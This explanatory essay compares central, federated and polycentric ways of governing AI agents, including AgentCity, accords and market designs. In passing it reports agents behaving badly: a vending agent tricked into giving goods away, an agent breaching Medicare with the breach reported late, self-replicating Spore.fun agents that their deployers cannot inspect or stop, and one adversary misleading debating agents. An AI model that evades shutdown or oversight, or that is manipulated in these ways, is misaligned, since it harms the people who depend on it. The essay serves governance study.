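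This gives six companies the same timetable, but so far not the same standard. Each can write its own minimum controls and choose its own auditor, and one auditor's approval may mean much less than another's. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve the problem among the six. Amazon, which hosts other companies' agents through its AgentCore service, is not one of the six.

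Britain's proposal is wider and less definite. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

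Burnham's main concern is AI that builds its own successors, and the four guardrails could apply to a single model that never interacts with another agent. Quick incident reports would still help with interacting agents if governments agreed on a common form. But G20 countries have very different interests in AI, so governments will probably have to choose between a strict compact and one that more countries will join, as they did with the Paris Agreement. Every member would readily agree that humans should keep control, but getting them to admit foreign inspectors would be much harder.

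### Whether one rule produces consistent enforcement

A common rule can still lead to very different outcomes if enforcement differs. Suppose two countries apply the same €100,000 fine to false claims about seats, and an airline gains €20,000 from making them. One country's regulator catches half of all offenders, so the expected fine is €50,000 and lying does not pay. The other regulator has few staff and catches 5 per cent, so the expected fine is only €5,000 and lying is profitable. To deter the airline, the second country would need a fine of more than €400,000 or a regulator that catches more offenders.

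Under the central standard, firms look for weak enforcement instead of lenient rules. The EU's AI Act limits this by covering systems whose outputs people use in the EU, so a company gains little by moving its offices abroad, but regulators within the EU can still differ in how strictly they enforce the rules. A single European supervisor would not necessarily be strict either. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that governments in general struggle to provide the technical expertise and investment needed to oversee agents. Pooling 27 small national budgets would avoid some duplication, but the total might still be too small.

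Agents cause another difficulty because the same agent can behave well in one place and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later attempt used better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the offices of the Wall Street Journal, however, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and bought live fish.

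An examiner who had tested the improved system only at Anthropic might have approved it for both offices. The examiner would have applied one standard consistently but learned little about how the agent would behave in a newsroom full of people trying to trick it. This was only one experiment with small sums at stake, but it suggests that a common standard for agents should require tests in several settings and further checks after release.

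A consistent standard can still be wrong, and an error in a central rule affects everyone it covers. Central standards are therefore safest for rules that depend little on local circumstances, such as the ban on disclosing passport numbers.

### What voluntary and technical standards can do

Some standards need no enforcement. If the airline's agent ignores A2A's message format, assistants that use A2A cannot book its seats, and the airline loses money. This is why MCP and A2A could spread without inspectors. By contrast, the airline may gain bookings by breaking a rule against lying about the last seat, and it gains most when its rivals are honest and travellers have learned to trust what agents tell them. Economists call the first situation a coordination problem and the second a social dilemma. A purely technical standard can solve a coordination problem, but in a social dilemma somebody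 usually has to detect and punish cheating.

Companies may have reasons both to follow and to evade standards for agent identity and incident reporting. An airline wants its agent to have a valid identity so that customers' assistants can find it. But if a marketplace has expelled the agent, the airline may prefer to register it again under a different owner's name, still in a valid format. Companies can also agree on an incident form and then leave it blank. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and a better form would not have made it report the breach sooner.

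Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that don't comply. This would not have led to a report in the Medicare case, because the duty falls on the organisation under attack, and Services Australia did not know that an agent had broken in. The British government has promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services. An incident standard for agents would have to apply to the agent's owner as well as its victim.

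Software can enforce a few rules of conduct by itself, if a program can check them from the message alone. A payment network, for example, can refuse any transfer that lacks the owner's digital signature, whatever an agent says. This method fails when an agent claims that only one seat is left, because the message looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

A voluntary standard is more effective when a binding duty backs it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for example, gives laboratories a known way to comply with the AI Act. A laboratory that declines to sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Private parties can create similar pressure, for instance if an insurer refuses to cover agents built on a model that no outsider has audited.

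The White House Accord imposes no such legal duty. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, that Trump called it morally binding, and that its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. For now, a company that misses the January deadline risks its reputation and its relations with the administration. Those risks may be enough to sway six companies that the public watches closely, but they would put little pressure on the maker of a small booking agent, because most travellers will never know the maker's name.

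## How distributed governance meets the same tests

Critics of central governance usually want to divide the work among agents' owners, the platforms where agents meet, or the agents themselves. Any such arrangement faces the same five demands as a central body:

- reach: having authority over agents that belong to other people;
- fit: having rules that suit local circumstances;
- capacity: keeping up with what the agents do;
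- answerability: treating members fairly, and finding somebody to answer for harm;
- consistency: treating the same conduct in the same way.

A central body has trouble with several of these, but an alternative may have the same trouble or worse.

### How AgentCity divides power

AgentCity is one of the most detailed designs for governing agents without a single ruler. Agents legislate by voting on how to divide work and on what terms. Software executes the results as smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. Humans adjudicate disputes. Every agent, including any helper that another agent creates, is traceable to a human owner, who bears the penalties. The thesis is that if each owner has good reason to keep their own agents in line, the whole population will behave as people want without rules from above.

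Suppose the conference trip went through AgentCity. An agent proposes splitting it into a flight, a hotel and a payment, and finds at least five sponsors. The system publishes data on past performance, takes a straw poll and runs up to three rounds of discussion. The agents then rank all the proposals, and the one that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins, provided at least 60 per cent of agents took part. Software checks the winning proposal against fixed limits, including its budget, and turns it into a contract. The process repeats if the hotel task needs to be split into searching and booking.

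In a population of 1,000, those two votes would need at least 1,200 complete rankings to organise one trip. Self-government therefore uses capacity too, although voting on many tasks together would spread the work of voting across them. AgentCity's planned experiment does this by voting between batches of 25 tasks.

Agents then bid for each task, and the highest score wins:

score = 0.6 × reputation × match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

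"Match" is how well the agent's abilities suit the task. Suppose two agents match a $100 task perfectly. One has a reputation of 0.9, asks $80 and scores 0.62. The other is new, with the starting reputation of 0.5, and asks $40. It scores 0.54 and would have to charge less than $20 to win. The formula protects customers from unknown agents and established agents from competition. A separate limit on concentration still lets one agent take roughly 63 per cent of the tasks.

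The winning agent must lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of its work record before anyone evaluates the result, so it cannot quietly rewrite the record later. Monitoring software freezes an agent whose behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern. A panel of at least five human adjudicators then decides whether to lift the freeze or penalise the owner, who has put down a deposit. For the deposit to deter cheating, it has to satisfy:

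chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

If an agent could keep $300 for a room it never booked, and the system caught half of such cases and took the whole deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $600 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large travel company could afford that for each of its agents, but a family guesthouse might not be able to.

### What stays central in AgentCity

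The agents write only the lowest of three layers of rules:

| Layer | What it settles | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | Who takes part and what the system is for | People |
| Meta-contracts | How agents legislate, how software executes and how people adjudicate | People |
| Operational contracts | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, from approved templates |

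Agents cannot change the upper two layers or add templates. A group of hotels could choose a deadline that suited it, but would have to ask the people in charge for any type of contract that the templates did not cover.

The system supplies four clerk agents. The Registrar establishes who owns each agent, the Speaker runs debates, the Regulator publishes performance data and checks compliance, and the Codifier turns proposals into contracts. The design relies on all four being trustworthy, with no analysis of what would happen if somebody corrupted one. A corrupt Registrar could register one person's hundred agents to a hundred fictitious owners, so penalties would not reach the real owner. By contrast, software compares every finished contract with the proposal, so it would catch a Codifier that changed the agreed terms.

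The human panel is another centre, since it can amend the constitution. AgentCity tries to make bribery expensive by requiring adjudicators to put up stakes that together equal the value of the mission they oversee. To buy the five votes needed for a two-thirds majority on a panel of seven, a briber would have to cover at least five-sevenths of that value, or about 71 per cent. The designers call this economically irrational. It would be for someone who stood to gain half the mission's value, but someone who could take all of it would still keep 29 per cent. (The design also includes a watchdog mechanism, which may close some of that gap.)

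The finances also require central decisions. Under the default settings, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so the people who set the fees would have to intervene.

Fixed rules stop a temporary majority of agents from voting away its own supervision, much as a constitution does. But they mean that AgentCity still has central control, in its rules instead of in a governor, and a mistake in those rules would affect every agent. The designers also acknowledge that if the adjudicators were compromised and most agents were hostile, no defence would be left.

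### An experiment without results

AgentCity's main experiment is to have 200 agents work through 250 tasks over 200 rounds, drawing on a shared pool of resources. Their prompts make 60 per cent of them cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent adversarial. The experiment compares four versions:

- no rules at all;
- rules that exist only in the agents' prompts;
- rules that smart contracts enforce, without economic incentives;
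- the complete system, with incentives and adjudication.

The plan is to run each version ten times. Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents will arrive, five of them voting as a bloc, 20 agents with high reputations will disappear, and one finished piece of work will fail its quality check. The designers predict that the complete system will finish at least eight of ten milestones and that agents without rules will finish fewer than four. A second planned experiment, with populations from 50 to 1,000, will compare only the complete system and agents without rules.

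AgentCity has no results yet, so its thesis is untested. Its designers registered 25 predictions in advance, with the findings that would refute each, but the April 2026 paper describes the experiments as still in progress. They had run only pilots with five agents and mock contracts, to check that the set-up worked.

None of the experiment's four versions has a competent central regulator, so even good results would not show how AgentCity compares with one. They could show that AgentCity beats anarchy, or that enforced contracts beat written requests, but not that agents make better rules than a marketplace would. The experiment also replaces the human adjudicators with a program that follows fixed decision rules, which is likely to be more consistent than people. With ten runs per version, the experiment can reliably detect only very large differences.

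An outside test would be especially useful because the designers work for a blockchain foundation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) sets out the NetX Foundation's wider plan for agent economies, in which a NETX token is used to pay for coordination and as the deposit that misbehaving agents lose. NetX's own public blockchain and an associated organisation, the NetX DAO, govern at the global level. The foundation would benefit if people concluded that agents need a blockchain to govern them, although AgentCity can run on other blockchains and a commercial interest does not make a design wrong.

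### The governance vacuum

AgentCity's penalties require an owner to penalise. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, examine systems that may not have one. They describe a "governance vacuum", in which AI systems are consequential enough to need governing but lack what existing methods rely on. This vacuum can take the form of an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person or company to hold responsible, or an incapacitation gap, where there is an identifiable owner but acting against that owner does not stop the system.

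They trace the vacuum to six layers: the model, its training, the computers it runs on, the harness around it, its identity and its ownership. For example, someone could download a freely available model, retrain it at home, put it in a modified harness and run it on machines rented through an anonymous market, paying in cryptocurrency. Each step slightly weakens someone's control, and together they can leave a regulator with no one to contact and no way to shut the system down.

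Hu and Rong's most extreme AI example is Spore.fun. Its agents run in sealed hardware that even a machine's administrator cannot see into. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own computing. When the token's total market value passes a threshold, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. The system has produced five generations. Hu and Rong write that the people who originally deployed it cannot inspect the agents, seize their money or stop them.

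The clearest example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, though it is not an AI system. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024, a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept processing transactions.

Hu and Rong conclude that punishment had no effect on Tornado Cash's running code. But they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the money going through it, because intermediaries complied. The same approach might work on Spore.fun, since its agents need somebody to buy their tokens and supply their hardware.

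Hu and Rong want to build rules into the technical systems that agents depend on. Under ERC-8004, a draft identity standard for Ethereum, an agent cannot build a reputation without registering. A second draft standard, ERC-8183, withholds payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work. A guesthouse could use it to avoid paying a booking agent for a false booking, even if nobody knew who owned the agent.

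These rules bind only agents that use those systems, and an agent can move to a more permissive blockchain. They also give power to protocol designers, hardware makers and software maintainers, who may be less accountable to the public than regulators are. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions: the rules must have a legitimate source of authority, be open to challenge, have effects that people can inspect, and not be used by any group to dominate others. The second condition is hard to meet on a blockchain, because its records are made permanent to prevent tampering and so cannot be corrected.

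The vacuum is a problem for every form of governance, including distributed governance. Spreading control over the technology can leave nobody in charge, and adding more authorities does not help if none of them can intervene in the system. Hu and Rong's most practical point is that a public authority could instead regulate the designers and manufacturers, who are fewer and easier to identify than the agents' anonymous owners.

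### Who would run an insulated market

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in a market that can exclude any without an owner. Their larger worry is that general intelligence may first emerge from many specialised agents combining their skills, rather than from one model that a laboratory could test. No single developer would then be responsible for checking the result.

The proposed market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. To enter, an agent would need an unforgeable identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. It would build a reputation inside the market and deposit a bond before taking on consequential work. The market would quickly block any agent that betrayed other participants' trust. Tamper-proof records would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents, and circuit breakers would slow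 or stop trading if activity rose dangerously fast.

The market could also charge agents for the harm they cause others. A fee of a fifth of a cent per request would cancel out the $20 that the traveller's assistant saved by making ten thousand price requests, though too high a fee would also discourage useful comparisons.

Market rules are only one of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside controls such as liability law and insurance. The layers work best if they fail for unrelated reasons, which is hard to ensure because some of the monitors and judges would be AI models, and models tend to make the same mistakes.

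It is less clear who would run the market. Despite their doubts about centralised oversight, Tomašev and colleagues give the market a central directory of identities and accept that it needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure". These positions are compatible, because a central body may be unable to work out who caused every bad booking but still be able to check identities on entry and halt trading in an emergency.

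One proposal for distributed governance would give several independent bodies the power to investigate and intervene. Licensed auditors and insurers could compete to certify compliance. The proposal does not specify who would keep the directory or set the fees. Its proponents warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them against others.

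One safeguard would make capture harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some thresholds for intervention secret, so that agents could not stay just below them. Secrecy makes sense for catching fraud, but a hotel whose agent was suspended could not check that its rivals faced the same threshold unless an independent auditor could see the figures. The proposal is a design without experimental support, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many parts need further development.

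### Shared rules already in use

Some arrangements between firms have been tested or put into use. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payment-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, so this example does not yet involve agents from two firms governing their dealings together.

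Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, comes closer. It lets Commonwealth Bank debit cardholders and Westpac credit cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the bank that issued the card can each see that an agent made the purchase.

Reid and colleagues list Agent Pay among open environments, presumably because an agent may shop with merchants it has never dealt with before. The payment link is still federated, as in the trip example, where the banks would know that the traveller's assistant had paid for the room but not whether it had chosen the right dates. The launch shows that competing firms can agree on a way to recognise agents, but there is no evidence from it yet that doing so reduces fraud or disputes.

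Shared rules can also deal with problems that neither buyer nor seller could solve alone. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent last checked its authority when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. By then the seller may be preparing the goods, and the buyer cannot simply cancel. A marketplace could require agents to confirm their authority just before closing a deal, and give both owners a cooling-off period afterwards.

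Members could also sign their agents' logs and combine them after a dispute. The airline could not then replace its record later, though the signature would not prove that the record was true. Combining logs would fill much of the gap left when each firm records only what happens in its own systems. But this requires compatible systems, and Reid and colleagues warn that large vendors may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently.

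### What open environments lack

A firm whose agents deal with strangers can protect itself to some extent. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker, limiting what the firm's own agents may spend, and keeping them to trusted infrastructure. Other controls need many parties to act together:

| Control | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | An issuer that everybody trusts | A standards body with government funding |
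| Reputation | Resistance to fake identities, and reasons to report bad experiences | Platforms acting together |
| Emergency halts and reversals | A forum for joint decisions, and legal protection for whoever orders a halt | Platforms and registries, if a standards body brought them together |
| Monitoring of whole populations | A place from which to see enough of the activity | Firms that volunteer to pool their data |
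| Messages that people can read | Agreement to keep them readable as agents become more efficient | AI vendors and agent developers |

Identity matters most because reputation depends on it. Without a way to establish identity, one owner can create many agents that praise one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each. Some people may have good reasons to run that many, but a reputation system that counted each agent's opinion separately would give them far too much influence.

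The technical standards for agent identity are mature, and NIST is researching the subject, but no free, trusted central service issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. Let's Encrypt succeeded because it became a trusted central supplier of one narrow service and left millions of websites to govern themselves. A commercial platform has little reason to fill the gap, because it would be paying for identities for agents it doesn't control.

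An identity service also needs a way to cancel credentials. If nobody stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, some of them may not learn that it has been cancelled. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Better identities would not make agents good judges of one another. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Language models that summarise reputations also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Participants in Ostrom's experiments could monitor one another easily and well, but agents may not be able to.

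### The three arrangements compared

In the table, M marks entries based on measurement (an experiment or a count), and A marks entries based on argument, including legal analysis. The measurements come from different settings, and no study has compared all three arrangements on the same task. The federated column has no measurements, although federated arrangements are the ones firms have come closest to using.

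| Demand | Central | Federated | Polycentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Law can bind unwilling owners within its jurisdiction (A) | Binds only members (A) | Binds only those who join (A); many agents on one open platform shared an owner (M) |
| Fit | A single rule may ignore local knowledge (A), but people obeyed an imposed rule as well as an identical one they had chosen (M) | Members can negotiate rules that suit them (A) | Self-managing groups of people earned more in one experiment (M); agents may not do the same (A) |
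| Capacity | Orchestrators caught errors slightly better than peers did, in small teams with one owner (M) | Members can pool logs and test their agents together (A) | Peer teams succeeded about as often as orchestrated ones (M), but one adversary could mislead a group (M) |
| Answerability | A lone leader took more than the whole surplus in simulations (M); audits and courts could restrain it (A) | Contracts can name a responsible firm and settle disputes (A) | Competing leaders still took 91.9% of the surplus in simulations (M) |
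| Consistency | One rule for everyone, though enforcement may vary (A) | One rule for members, but not for outsiders (A) | Rules differ unless groups adopt a common standard (A) |
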